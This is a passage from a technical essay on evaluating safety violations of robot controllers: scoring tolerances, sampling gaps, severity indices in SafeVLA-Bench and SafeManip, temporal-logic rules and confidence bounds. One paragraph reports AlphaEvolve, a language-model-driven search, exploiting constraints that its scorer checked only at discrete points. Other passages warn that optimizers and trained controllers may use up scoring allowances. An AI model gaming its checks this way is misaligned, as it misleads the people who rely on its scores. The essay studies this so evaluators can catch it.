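In the wall test, the evaluator's instrument takes a reading every 20 ms. The robot's top speed is 1 m/s, so between two readings of exactly zero it could have come 10 mm too close and returned. This adds to the scoring tolerance. Two consecutive readings of −20 mm both pass, but the robot could have been 30 mm too close between them.

The gap is much smaller while the filter works as designed. At the limit, sensor error and disturbance together let the robot approach at no more than 90 mm/s, or 1.8 mm per interval. Only a fault could produce the full 10 mm. But if the evaluator had taken five readings a second, the formula that gives 10 mm would give 100 mm, nearly the depth of the worst episode in the test.

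Forces can rise and fall much faster than positions. If a blow lasts 10 ms and the log records one snapshot every 50 ms, the blow has a one-in-five chance of being logged. If many violations in a log last exactly one sample, others have probably been missed. Recording the peak force in each interval instead of a snapshot fixes this on a real machine, but it may not be enough in a simulation, where the peak itself can be wrong. Fan and colleagues caution that their simulator, MuJoCo, computes contact once per step, which smooths brief impacts and makes their size partly an artefact of the software.

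### Commands that the simulator cancels

Many simulators keep a robot from overlapping a wall by discarding the part of a commanded motion that would take it into the wall and keeping the part along the wall, so that the robot slides. Suppose a simulated robot is 5 mm from touching a wall and the controller commands a step of 20 mm toward it and 10 mm sideways. The robot moves 5 mm forward and 10 mm sideways. The command would have taken the robot 15 mm into the wall, and a real robot would have hit it, but the log shows a gap of zero and a violation depth of zero.

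This matters when the limit is the surface of an object. It can't happen at the wall robot's 0.50 m limit, because nothing solid is at that distance.

Deng and colleagues measured how much sliding can hide safety violations in TwoRoom, a task where a disk moves between two rooms. A controller that plans directly from camera images reached the goal in 203 of 300 runs (67.7%). It violated their safety rules, which also cover the commanded path, in 89 of those 203 runs, so it arrived safely in only 38.0% of all runs. They then changed the simulator so that the disk lost the rest of its step on first contact. The same controller now reached the goal in 39.0% of runs, which suggests that most of its unsafe arrivals had depended on sliding. Their own method reached the goal in 54.0% of runs both with and without sliding, and had no collisions.

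An evaluator who can't change the simulator can compare the commanded movement with the actual movement. Large differences near obstacles, or many cases where the gap to an obstacle is exactly zero, mean the simulator is correcting the controller.

### Optimizers that use the allowance

Sensor noise pushes a robot over its limit at random, whereas an optimizer keeps whatever improves its objective. If crossing the limit improves that objective and crossings within the tolerance carry no penalty, the optimizer may use the whole tolerance.

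The clearest cases come from integer programming, in which some variables may take only whole values. A planner might use a variable x as a switch, with 0 for closed and 1 for open, and let y be the flow through a pipe. The constraint

y ≤ 1,000,000 · x

is meant to force the flow to zero when the switch is closed. But computers round, so Gurobi treats x as a whole number if it lies within 0.00001 of one. With x = 0.0000099999, the switch counts as closed and the flow can reach 9.999. If opening the pipe costs money, the plan gets almost ten units of flow without paying. Replacing the million with 1,000, where the planner knows that the flow never exceeds 1,000, cuts the leak to 0.01.

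Gurobi calls such leaks "trickle flows" and offers a setting that makes the solver work harder to avoid solutions that exploit the tolerance. In *Binary variables which are not zero*, a question on the company's support site, a user who plans energy networks describes a switch that the solver returned as 0.00000199. The user's program multiplied this value by 13,000 and used the result, about 0.026, in the next round of planning. Other constraints in that round treated the same switch as exactly zero, and the solver found no solution until the user tightened the tolerance to 10⁻⁹.

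A solver can return a solution that is slightly out of bounds because it has a better objective value, even though Gurobi states that its solver does not explicitly search for such solutions. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) reports that solvers for nonlinear problems can tend to exploit their tolerances in this way. The paper improves some records by margins about as small as the usual tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so the tolerance alone could have produced a record. The solvers therefore ran with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, and a separate check then required every constraint to hold with zero tolerance.

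A scoring tolerance can affect a learned controller only if it influences training or selection. Suppose the wall robot's developers train 50 versions and keep the fastest one whose tolerance-adjusted violation rate is zero. A version that cuts each corner by 19 mm then has an advantage over one that respects the limit, even if ε had no influence on training.

There is little evidence that trained controllers use all of a scoring tolerance. The closest results concern allowances in the training objective. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, three versions of a controller for a simulated navigation task had to keep only their average cost within a budget of 25. Their final averages were 23.7, 24.9 and 26.2, and they exceeded the budget in 35% to 39% of episodes. In a simulated running task, however, the same three versions used less than half of the budget. The paper also tested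 a training tolerance, and both reward and violations rose, but this is weak evidence too. With a tolerance of zero, the penalty for violations could rise during training but never fall, which made the controller overcautious. The tolerance removed that problem, so the extra violations need not mean that the controller was exploiting the tolerance.

Some methods stay well below the violation rate they are allowed. The method in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* is deliberately conservative, and its violation rates settled between a quarter and a half of the permitted level.

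Stronger evidence of exploitation comes from AlphaEvolve, which is not a controller. It uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps those that score best on a mathematical problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited constraints that the scoring program checked only at discrete points. Violations between those points didn't lower the score, so the search found them. A controller selected by a score that ignores the time between samples, or the first 20 mm of depth, is under similar pressure to commit violations there.

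If a controller uses its tolerance, the recorded depths cluster just below ε. The depths in the wall test don't cluster there, since only three of the 37 shallow episodes went deeper than 15 mm.

### A tolerance chosen after the results

Anyone who has seen the depths can choose the violation rate. In the wall test, a tolerance of 110 mm would bring it down to zero. The choice can also decide a comparison. Suppose a competing robot violates the limit in only ten of 1,000 episodes, but by 25 mm each time:

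| Tolerance | Wall robot | Competitor | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 4% | 1% | Competitor |
| 20 mm | 0.3% | 1% | Wall robot |
| 30 mm | 0.3% | 0% | Competitor |

Each developer could pick a tolerance that favours their own robot and defend it as a reasonable round number.

Fan and colleagues checked their own rankings for this problem by rescoring the same episodes with different limits. They applied six moderate changes to each of five sets of tasks and three safety measures, which gave 90 comparisons. The best controller stayed the same in 72 of them, but that overstates the rankings' stability because in 33 of the 90 the change didn't alter any score. Among the other 57, the best controller stayed the same in 39. Changing the force limit affected the rankings most. When it rose from 200 to 500 newtons, the original safest controller was no longer the sole safest in any of the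 five sets of tasks.

As a safeguard, the researchers take their limits from outside the experiment. The 200-newton force limit is a stand-in based on a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, and the joint torque limit comes from the hardware. The researchers concede that the absolute violation rates still depend on where these limits are set, but the tested controllers had no influence on them.

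A tolerance looks suspicious when it has no stated source, differs from the one in an earlier version of the report, or lies just above a cluster of recorded violation depths. The 20 mm tolerance in the wall test lies just above such a cluster, because the deepest of the shallow violations reached 18 mm. The developers can answer the suspicion with a dated error budget that they finished before the test.

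### The Risk-Triggered Search audit

In November 2026, Deng and colleagues published safety rules that close several of these gaps. Their method, Risk-Triggered Search, leaves a camera-based controller unchanged but predicts whether its next plan will break a rule and, if so, looks for a safer one. To compare it fairly with other controllers, they judged them all with a separate program, which they call a process audit, that has access to the true positions.

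The audit is most thorough in TwoRoom. At each step, it follows the path that the controller commanded, before the simulator corrects for collisions, and finds the deepest point at which the disk would have overlapped a wall. It also checks whether the disk still overlaps a wall after the correction. An episode fails if it breaks any of three limits, with a numerical tolerance of 0.001 pixels on the two that measure depth:

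| Limit | What it catches | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.501 pixels deep in any step | One deep push into a wall, even if the simulator cancels it | A push of 0.5 pixels |
| At most 1.001 pixels of added penetration per episode | Many separate shallow pushes | Two pushes of 0.5 pixels, plus any number of additions of up to 0.001 pixels |
| At most two steps in a row with penetration | A disk that stays slightly inside a wall | Two steps inside and one outside, repeated |

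The second and third limits catch different behaviour. The audit defines added penetration as the deepest overlap on the commanded path minus the disk's overlap at the start of the step. A disk that moves 0.4 pixels into a wall and stays there adds 0.4 pixels in the first step and nothing afterwards. The running total never reaches its limit, but the episode fails when the count of consecutive steps reaches three. If the disk instead makes three separate pushes of 0.4 pixels with pauses between them, the count stays below three, but the episode fails because the total comes to 1.2 pixels. With only the limit on depth, a controller could push 0.5 pixels into a wall at all 50 steps of an episode and pass.

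The numerical tolerance excludes at most 0.05 pixels from the running total over 50 steps, because it applies only to additions of up to 0.001 pixels. The limits permit more. A controller could push 0.029 pixels into a wall in 34 of the 50 steps, always two in a row and then one clear step, and still pass with a total of 0.986 pixels. Deng and colleagues don't derive the limits of 0.5 pixels, 1.0 pixels and two steps from any estimate of error or harm, so a reader can't tell whether such behaviour is acceptable.

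In the other four tasks, the audit limits only the depth of a violation, and the permitted depth is so small that a lasting violation within it hardly matters. In a maze task, the audit again follows the whole commanded path. In the remaining three, it checks positions after each internal step of the simulator and could miss a peak between steps. In a task where a gripper moves a cube, the audit represents the gripper as a 25 mm-radius sphere around its grasp point, so a part of the gripper outside that sphere can enter the forbidden zone without breaking a rule.

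Even so, the audit shows a good deal that an evaluator would miss by recording only whether the controllers reached their goals. In TwoRoom, the original controller reached the goal in 93.5% of the main test runs but did so safely in 75.5%. In the robot-arm task, it reached the goal in 81.5% of runs but safely in only 8.5%. Risk-Triggered Search reduced the share of runs with violations from 21.5% to 2.3% in TwoRoom, and from 84.5% to 37.8% with the arm.

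### The violation rate as a function of ε

An evaluator can report the violation rate at many tolerances instead of defending one. Fan and colleagues do this for their simulated arms, though at only three force limits. In the kitchen tasks, the average share of unsafe episodes was 73.7% with a limit of 100 newtons, 50.9% with 200 and 23.2% with 500.

Their results also show why each constraint needs its own curve. In the kitchen, raising the permitted displacement of nearby objects from 5 mm to 50 mm lowered the unsafe share only from 50.9% to 50.7%. Perhaps few objects moved more than 5 mm, or the same episodes also failed on force or tilt. The combined rate doesn't show which. They add that a 50 mm limit no longer separates touching an object from pushing it, so a curve extended too far stops measuring the same thing.

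For the wall test, the curve looks like this:

| Tolerance ε | Episodes with a deeper violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 40 | 4.0% |
| 2 mm | 40 | 4.0% |
| 5 mm | 31 | 3.1% |
| 10 mm | 15 | 1.5% |
| 15 mm | 6 | 0.6% |
| 18 mm | 3 | 0.3% |
| 20 mm | 3 | 0.3% |
| 50 mm | 3 | 0.3% |
| 60 mm | 2 | 0.2% |
| 75 mm | 1 | 0.1% |
| 110 mm | 0 | 0% |

The exact tolerance makes no difference where the curve is flat. The rate stays at 4.0% from 0 to 2 mm, the range of the instrument's error. It is flat again from 18 mm to just under 60 mm because no episode had a maximum depth in that range, so the evaluator can't improve the score by adjusting ε within it. This gap is a reason to suspect that the shallow and deep violations have different causes, but it doesn't show that the 37 excluded episodes were harmless.

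If the violation rate drops steeply as the tolerance increases, the result depends heavily on the tolerance chosen. Between 3 and 18 mm, each extra millimetre removes about two and a half episodes, and the rate falls by more than nine tenths. Reporting only the rate at 20 mm hides this drop. If the drop ends at a depth that the developers calculated beforehand, as it does here at 18 mm, the violations are at least no deeper than the known errors allow. A sudden drop just below the evaluator's tolerance is a warning. The robot that always stops 19 mm too close, for example, would have a rate of 100% at every tolerance below 19 mm and zero from there on.

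No reasonable tolerance removes the violations in the long tail, from 60 to 110 mm. A single bad reading or command is unlikely to explain them. The wall robot's deviations shrink by a tenth at each update, so a deep violation takes a sustained run of large errors. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) shows that this also holds for controllers trained to work without their safety filter, if their command is a speed. Suppose a fault makes the wall robot approach 0.5 m/s faster than the barrier condition permits. One step of this takes it 10 mm past the limit, and it needs nine such steps in a row to go deeper than 60 mm. The three deep episodes fit this pattern, with a total of 45 steps deeper than 20 mm, or an average of about 0.3 s per episode. The evaluator should look at each of these episodes. The robot could also go deeper than 110 mm, which is only the worst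 depth in these 1,000 episodes.

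## Telling acceptable deviations from substantial ones

A 20 mm tolerance excludes 37 of the wall test's 40 violating episodes, but it doesn't establish which of the 40 matter. Developers who call a violation "small" may mean that their error budget can explain it, or that it is too shallow to hurt anyone or break anything. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while the other is false.

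### Explained and harmless are separate properties

The wall robot's error budget can account for violations up to 18 mm deep. Whether a violation that deep does harm depends on what is near the wall, which the budget doesn't cover. Suppose the 0.50 m limit marks how far a worker's hand extends from a control panel on the wall. A violation of 18 mm is then within the allowance but unacceptable, because the robot can hit the hand.

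Now suppose the wall is bare and the designer chose 0.50 m to leave room for shelves that nobody has installed yet. A violation of 60 mm then does no harm, but it still shows that one of the theorem's premises failed.

| | Up to 18 mm: the budget can explain it | Deeper than 18 mm: the budget can't explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless at this depth** | Acceptable, but still a violation to report | A warning: find the false premise before relying on the guarantee again |
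| **Harmful at this depth** | The guarantee is too weak for this use: add a design margin or reduce the errors | Substantial on both counts: stop using the robot until someone has found and fixed the cause |

All 40 episodes belong in the bottom row if there is a hand at the limit, and in the top row if there is only a bare wall. The 20 mm tolerance happens to separate the columns, but it does not determine the row.

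The remedies differ too. When a violation is explained but harmful, the robot may be working as the theorem describes, so the developers could search for a fault and find none. They have to move the stopping point inward by at least 18 mm or buy better sensors.

An unexplained violation is easier to ignore when it causes no harm, but ignoring it is risky. Once a premise of the 18 mm bound has failed, the bound no longer applies, and the fault that caused a 60 mm violation may later cause one of 300 mm.

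Sometimes both questions have the same answer. If the worker's hand extends only 0.45 m from the wall, harm begins at a depth of 50 mm. In that case the 37 shallow episodes are acceptable and the three deep ones are substantial. Any tolerance from 18 mm to 50 mm gives that result. But the result depends on where the hand is, so the evaluator can't reuse the tolerance in another workplace.

### Where harm thresholds come from

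Choosing the depth at which a violation becomes harmful requires knowledge of the setting, such as how far people reach or what force injures them. Fan and colleagues follow this principle in SafeVLA-Bench, taking its limits from standards, hardware and earlier benchmarks rather than from the tested controllers.

They also apply a constraint only where breaking it would be a real concern. A robot carrying an open cup should keep it upright, but a robot sliding a bottle into a wine rack has to tilt it by about 60°, so the tilt constraint doesn't apply to the wine rack task.

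A limit taken from an outside source may not suit the system being tested. The 200-newton force limit comes from a specification for contact with people, but the simulated scenes contain no people. Fan and colleagues' torque limit of 87 N·m is correct for the arm's four larger joints but far too lenient for the wrist joints, whose limit is 12 N·m. No controller in their results exceeded 87 N·m, but this is weak evidence that the wrist joints were safe.

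They rejected one threshold for this reason. They wrote a ninth constraint, on the twisting load that outside objects put on the robot, in fewer than 100 lines of code and used it to rescore 600 stored episodes in 1.3 seconds. It flagged 4.0% to 6.5% of each controller's episodes, many of which had passed the existing constraints. But the only limit they had was again 87 N·m, which applies to a joint's motor and not to an outside load. They couldn't justify using that limit, so they left the constraint out of the scores.

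### The severity score in SafeVLA-Bench

To measure how bad a violation is, Fan and colleagues give each constraint a second, higher value called the severe anchor. The severity of a violation is

d = min(1, excess over the threshold / distance from the threshold to the anchor)

For contact force, the severity score rises linearly from 0 at the threshold of 200 N to 1 at the anchor of 400 N, and is capped at 1. A contact of 201 N scores 1/200 = 0.005. A contact of 500 N would score 300/200 = 1.5 without the cap, so it scores 1. A yes-or-no count records each contact as one violation, even though their severity scores differ by a factor of 200.

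| Constraint | Threshold | Severe anchor | Meaning of the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force (three versions) | 200 N | 400 N | Twice the threshold |
| Movement of a nearby object | 5 mm | 10 mm | A clear push, not a touch |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° | 30° | A cup of water spills |
| Slip of a held object | 20 mm | 50 mm | The object has clearly fallen |
| Joint torque | 87 N·m | 174 N·m | Twice the threshold |
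| Arm touches itself | Any contact | None | Every violation scores 1 |

An episode's score is its worst severity on any constraint that applies. The Violation Severity Index (VSI) is the average score over all episodes, with safe ones counted as zero, so it equals the share of unsafe episodes multiplied by their average severity.

The index caps each score, so a 4,000 N contact counts the same as a 400 N one. Averaging also hides severity, since 200 episodes with a 201 N contact add as much to the index as one episode with a 400 N contact. A report that uses the index should also state the largest contact force in newtons.

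### What the benchmark found

The tests covered 18 controllers on tabletop tasks and nine on kitchen tasks. Fifteen of the tabletop controllers completed more than 90% of their tasks, yet each violated at least one constraint in 18% to 28% of episodes. On the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each controller's successful episodes contained a violation.

Controllers that succeeded more often were not reliably safer. Five of the kitchen controllers, tested on the same tasks from the same starting positions, had success rates from 43.1% to 81.9%, but their shares of safe episodes were all between 48.9% and 52.0%. Across the main comparison, however, violations were more common in failed episodes (58%) than in successful ones (22%).

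The frequency of violations and their severity could give opposite rankings. The kitchen had more successful but unsafe episodes than the tabletop (25.1% of all episodes against 17.9%), but fewer with the maximum severity score (4.5% against 7.1%). Among the kitchen controllers, π0 had the lowest rate of unsafe successes (12.3%) but the worst severity index (0.318), while a related controller, π0.5, had a rate of 19.8% and the best index (0.195). Part of the reason is that π0 completed only 32.4% of its tasks, so it had few successes that could be unsafe. But its violations were also more severe, with an average severity of 0.57 against 0.40 for π0.5, calculated by dividing the index by the share of unsafe episodes.

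The threshold may be too strict for some tasks. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, no controller moved an object from a drawer to the counter without breaking a constraint. The controllers may not have been careful enough, or the task may be impossible within the limits. Fan and colleagues leave this open because they can't distinguish the two explanations with their data.

In a small trial with a real arm, violations were judged from video. The arm completed 26 of 40 attempts, and in four of those 26 the object slipped or fell before the intended release but still landed in the box. Video can't show how deep a violation is, so this trial gives only yes-or-no results.

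Over three training runs, retraining one controller with the safety verdicts raised its average share of safe episodes from 85.0% to 90.8% and lowered its severity index from 0.107 to 0.060. The improvement is useful, but the same thresholds served as both training target and test. A controller trained this way could learn to stay just inside the thresholds, so an evaluator should also check how close it comes to them.

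### How much the thresholds and anchors matter

When Fan and colleagues rescored the same episodes with other limits, the absolute figures changed a great deal. On the tabletop tasks, an average of 78.1% of episodes were safe with the standard limits, 60.9% with a force limit of 100 N and 87.0% with one of 500 N. Relaxing the force, displacement, tilt and torque limits together raised the average to 94.9%. The severity index was 0.139 with the standard limits, 0.270 at 100 N and 0.092 at 500 N.

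Rankings changed less, although in the earlier results the safest controller often no longer ranked first when the force limit changed. Across the six moderate changes, the ranking by severity stayed slightly closer to the original order (average rank correlation 0.87) than the ranking by share of safe episodes did (0.81). A correlation of 1 means an identical order.

None of these variants moves an anchor while keeping its threshold fixed, although the anchor's position is the most arbitrary part of the score. With an anchor at 600 N instead of 400 N, a 300 N contact would score 0.25 instead of 0.5. The anchor is set at twice the threshold because the specification permits about twice as much force on a person in a brief impact as in sustained pressure. That rule does not imply that a blow to a kitchen cabinet becomes severe at 400 N.

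Fan and colleagues answer that the factor is a heuristic for scaling. An anchor marks where a violation clearly exceeds what the constraint is meant to catch, and it doesn't represent the same amount of harm for every constraint. They also fixed the anchors independently of the tested controllers. This defence is fair for comparing two controllers on one constraint but weaker for the index, which takes the worst score across constraints, so that pushing a bowl 10 mm counts the same as a 400 N blow. To judge harm, readers need the results for each constraint in its own unit.

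For the wall robot, doubling the limit would make no sense as an anchor, because a gap of 1.00 m is safer than one of 0.50 m. The anchor has to come from the setting. With the hand at 0.45 m as the anchor, an 18 mm violation scores 0.36 and all three deep episodes score 1, so the score does not distinguish 60 mm from 110 mm. With the wall itself as the anchor, the 18 mm violation scores 0.036 and the 110 mm violation scores 0.22.

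### What other measures catch and miss

Maximum depth is only one way to judge an episode. In the first of three invented episodes, the earlier calibration fault keeps the wall robot 19 mm too close for the full 20 s. In the second, the robot is 110 mm too close for 0.3 s (at a constant depth, for simplicity). In the third, it crosses the limit 50 separate times, each by 5 mm for a single 20 ms step.

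| Measure | Long and shallow | Short and deep | Repeated | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth | 19 mm | **110 mm** | 5 mm | Duration and repetition |
| Depth added up over time | **380 mm·s** | 33 mm·s | 5 mm·s | Whether a total comes from depth or duration |
| Total time in violation | **20 s** | 0.3 s | 1 s | Depth |
| Longest unbroken run | **20 s** | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | Depth and repetition |
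| Number of crossings | 1 | 1 | **50** | Depth and duration |

The deep episode is the worst by maximum depth but the mildest by total time. The choice of measure should depend on how the harm occurs. Injury from a blow depends mainly on its peak, so maximum depth or force is the right measure. A burn depends on both temperature and time, which favours summing the violation over time. If the robot blocks an emergency exit, how long it stays there matters more than how far it protrudes.

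Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argued in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that the total or average cost, the usual measure in safe training, hides long violations. They compared two paths through a forbidden zone that had similar total costs, though one included eight unsafe steps in a row and the other at most three.

Their measure, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, divides the longest unsafe run in each episode by the episode's length, takes the largest result in each batch of episodes, and averages over the batches. A stricter version averages only the worst batches. The long, shallow wall episode would score 1 and the short, deep one 0.015, because depth isn't part of the measure. Larger batches also tend to raise the score, since the largest of ten results is usually higher than a single result.

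### Violations per opportunity

A robot that never approaches the wall can't violate its limit there. If the wall robot came near the wall in only 400 of its 1,000 episodes, its 40 violating episodes are 4% of all episodes but 10% of those in which it could have violated the limit.

*SafeManip* makes this adjustment for robots that handle objects. It divides both the number of violations and the time spent in violation by the number of "triggered events", the occasions when a rule became relevant, such as the start of a grasp.

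Counting violations per triggered event keeps a drop in the number of events from being mistaken for a gain in safety. Three versions of the same controller, trained in different ways, completed between 17.8% and 54.7% of their kitchen tasks. The most successful version had 26% fewer violations than the least successful, but it also had 26% fewer triggered events because it made fewer fumbled attempts. Violations per event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055 across the three versions.

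Violations per event rose from about 0.03 on the simplest tasks to about 0.075 on the longest, while the share of the episode spent in violation per event fell.

A rate per opportunity can't replace the plain count, because someone who works beside the robot is exposed to every violation, however many attempts the robot makes. The two ways of counting also produced the same ranking in the main comparison of seven controllers.

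*SafeManip*'s definition of forbidden contact also contains a tolerance. A contact counts only if it lasts more than 20 consecutive time steps, or just over a second, regardless of its force. Contacts above 200 N are typically much shorter than that, so a hard, brief blow would fail Fan and colleagues' force test but pass in *SafeManip*, while a robot that leaned lightly on a cupboard for two seconds would pass the force test but fail in *SafeManip*. Both benchmarks use the same kitchen simulator, so two reports on the same robot can use "unsafe contact" to mean almost opposite things.

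A human reviewer checked the *SafeManip* monitor on recordings of people operating the robots and confirmed all 81 violations the monitor had flagged and all 19 cases it had passed. This is good evidence that the monitor rarely raises false alarms, but much weaker evidence that it rarely misses a violation, because 19 is a small sample and the reviewer applied the benchmark's own rules.

### Rules that include time

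Signal temporal logic can combine depth and duration more precisely. It is a formal language for rules about measurements over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Each rule assigns an episode a number called robustness, which is positive when the episode obeys the rule with room to spare and negative when the episode breaks it. For "always", robustness is the lowest value over the period, and for "eventually" it is the highest. The robustness of the rule "h is always at or above zero" is therefore the lowest h, which was −110 mm in the worst episode of the wall test.

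Other rules can limit how long h stays below zero. One might require that, at every moment, h be at or above zero at some point within the next second. The long, shallow episode violates this rule with a robustness of −19 mm. The deep episode satisfies it because the robot is back outside after 0.3 s. The episode with 50 crossings also satisfies it.

*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator for the total time a condition holds, which doesn't have to be continuous. With this operator, a rule could require the robot to keep its distance for at least 19.5 of the 20 seconds. The episode with 50 crossings breaks this rule because the crossings add up to a full second. The deep episode still passes, so the evaluator has to add a separate limit on depth. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several versions of robustness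 for planning, including one for duration and one that combines duration with severity.

Robustness has the same unit as the measurement in the rule, so a value of −5 may mean 5 mm or 5 newtons. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) therefore interpret it separately for each rule. They report the sum over all episodes, the worst episode, and the average over the violating ones. The sum can mislead because margins in safe episodes offset violations in others. When they retrained controllers for a racing game and a mobile robot, the sum improved for all six rules tested, but the worst episode improved for only three.

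They also suggest a simple check for rare but severe failures: whether the worst episode is far worse than the average violating one. In the wall test, the maximum depth averages between 12 and 16 mm over the 40 violating episodes, but the worst is 110 mm, so the developers should examine the deep episodes individually.

### Near misses

A near miss is an episode in which the robot comes close to breaking its limit but doesn't. A violation of 12 mm is not a near miss, even if it falls within the scoring tolerance. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys safety in systems that predict the effects of their actions. It recommends stating the margin that defines a near miss and keeping near misses separate from collisions and violations, because their severity and causes differ. The margin can be a distance, a force or the time left before a collision.

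Distance alone is a poor way to define near misses for the wall robot. Its safety filter lets it drive right up to the limit, so counting every approach within 10 mm of the limit would include many normal ones. Speed at a given distance is more informative. At 100 mm from the limit, the filter permits an approach at 0.5 m/s, and the budgeted errors could raise this to 0.59 m/s. If the robot approaches at 0.8 m/s at that distance, something is wrong, even when it stops in time. Such an episode isn't a violation, but it means the same for the theorem as a harmless but unexplained violation.

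### When no depth is acceptable

Measuring the depth of a violation makes sense when harm grows gradually, but some harm comes all at once. A walking robot either stays on its feet or falls, and a surgical tool that touches a non-sterile surface is no longer sterile, however light the touch. Fan and colleagues treat contact between two parts of the robot's own arm this way, giving any such contact the maximum severity score.

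The order of events can matter more than any distance. *SafeManip* checks whether a robot that has handled raw food goes on to touch clean dishes. The robot counts as contaminated until it cleans itself, and touching a clean dish before then is a violation with no depth to measure.

If the wall robot's limit were the top edge of a staircase instead of a line in front of a wall, the 18 mm allowance could not be used, both because a fall is serious and because the allowance's proof assumes that a robot past the limit can still back away. A robot with a wheel over the edge may not be able to. The scoring tolerance would have to be zero, the filter would need a design margin of at least 18 mm, and the evaluator would need a guard band on the safe side.

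A ban should apply only where a robot can do its task without breaking it. Fan and colleagues excluded a ban on any contact between arm and furniture from their safety score, because kitchen robots touch furniture all the time and have to grip a drawer to open it. If every useful robot breaks a ban, an evaluator can't use it to tell a careful robot from a dangerous one.

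## How much a nearly zero count proves

The rates calculated so far describe the 1,000 episodes that the evaluator ran. Anyone who plans to use the wall robot needs to know about future episodes, for which these rates are only estimates. A robot with a small chance of a violation may get through a whole test without one. Statistical bounds show how far the true violation probability p could plausibly be from the observed share. They depend on the number of independent trials, so the evaluator first has to decide what counts as an independent trial.

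### Steps, episodes and days

The million time steps in the wall test are not independent trials, because the violating steps are clustered in 40 episodes. Treating the steps as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.055% to 0.065% for the share of time in violation. If the episodes are the independent trials, and each violating episode contributes 15 violating steps, the interval is 0.043% to 0.081%, about four times as wide.

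Episodes are usually the right unit because each one starts from a randomly chosen state. But violations in different episodes can share a cause. Suppose a technician recalibrates the range sensor every morning, and the evaluator runs 100 episodes a day for ten days. A bad calibration affects all 100 episodes that day, and the test includes only ten calibrations. If 40 episodes had violations, all on the same day, "one bad day in ten" would describe the evidence better than "4% of episodes". Similarly, a claim about a training method needs several separately trained controllers, because a thousand episodes with one controller are evidence about that controller only.

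### The exact interval

If k of n independent episodes contain a violation, the standard way to bound p is the Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, defines its limits by two equations. In the notation used here, they are

Σ C(n, i) p_Uⁱ (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = β/2, summed from i = 0 to k

Σ C(n, i) p_Lⁱ (1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = β/2, summed from i = k to n

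C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of n. If the true probability were the upper limit p_U, the chance of a count of k or lower would be β/2. If it were the lower limit p_L, the chance of a count of k or higher would also be β/2. With no violations, the lower limit is zero. Spreadsheet programs can calculate both limits as quantiles of the beta distribution. The lower limit p_L is the β/2 quantile with parameters k and n − k + 1, and the upper limit p_U is the 1 − β/2 quantile with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

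For a 95% interval, β is 0.05. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true p.

| Violating episodes in 1,000 | Observed share | 95% interval | 95% upper bound alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (any depth) | 4% | 2.9% to 5.4% | 5.2% |
| 3 (deeper than 20 mm) | 0.3% | 0.06% to 0.87% | 0.77% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.37% | 0.30% |

The bounds in the last column put the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. They suit a reader who only needs to know how high p could be, but a report should say which kind of bound it gives. The second row is valid only if the evaluator chose the 20 mm tolerance before seeing the depths.

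The interval for 40 violations excludes the earlier promise of p = 1%. It includes the other promised value, p = 5%, but this doesn't prove that p is at most 5%. To show that with 95% confidence, the developers would have needed 38 or fewer violating episodes.

Failing to refute a claim can be very weak evidence for it. Lu considers a detector that must work at least 95% of the time. The evaluator tries it 20 times and rejects it only if it works 16 times or fewer. A detector that works only 80% of the time has a 41% chance of passing this test.

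Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For three violations in 1,000 episodes, it gives −0.04% to 0.64%. The lower limit is impossible and the upper limit is too low. With no violations, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the robot can never fail. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which Lu notes is inaccurate when p is close to 0 or 1. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, recommends a different approximation for general use and gives the exact method for small counts. Its worked example, a 90% interval of 7.1% to 40.1% for 4 defective items out of 20, is useful for checking software.

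### The rule of three

When the count is zero after n episodes, the 95% upper bound on p, the chance of a counted violation in an episode, is about 3/n. The chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications.

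For the wall robot, 1,000 episodes without a violation would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the fraction of episodes with one. This would not prove that the robot never violates its limit, because a robot that does so in one episode out of 400 still has an 8% chance of getting through 1,000 episodes without a violation.

Confirming that a probability is very small takes a long test. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs 29,956 clean episodes, which at 20 s each take nearly seven days of continuous driving. For 99% confidence, the evaluator needs about 46,000.

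A single violation raises the requirement for 95% confidence to about 47,400 episodes. But the evaluator can't simply extend the test after seeing that violation, because a robot whose true p is exactly 1 in 10,000 would then have two chances to pass, with no violations in the shorter test or one in the longer test. Its chance of passing would be nearly 8% instead of 5%. An evaluator who wants the option of extending a test has to include that option in the calculation from the start.

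### One run in ten

Kandel and Moura (2020), in *Safe Zero-Shot Model-Based Learning and Control*, reported a violation rate that looks much better per step than per run. Their controller starts with only an untrained neural network as its model of the machine and one safe first command, and learns everything else during a single run. While learning, it keeps a design margin calculated from its prediction errors. Because a small sample of errors can be misleading, the margin also covers the worst distribution of errors within a set distance of the recorded one, an approach called distributionally robust optimization.

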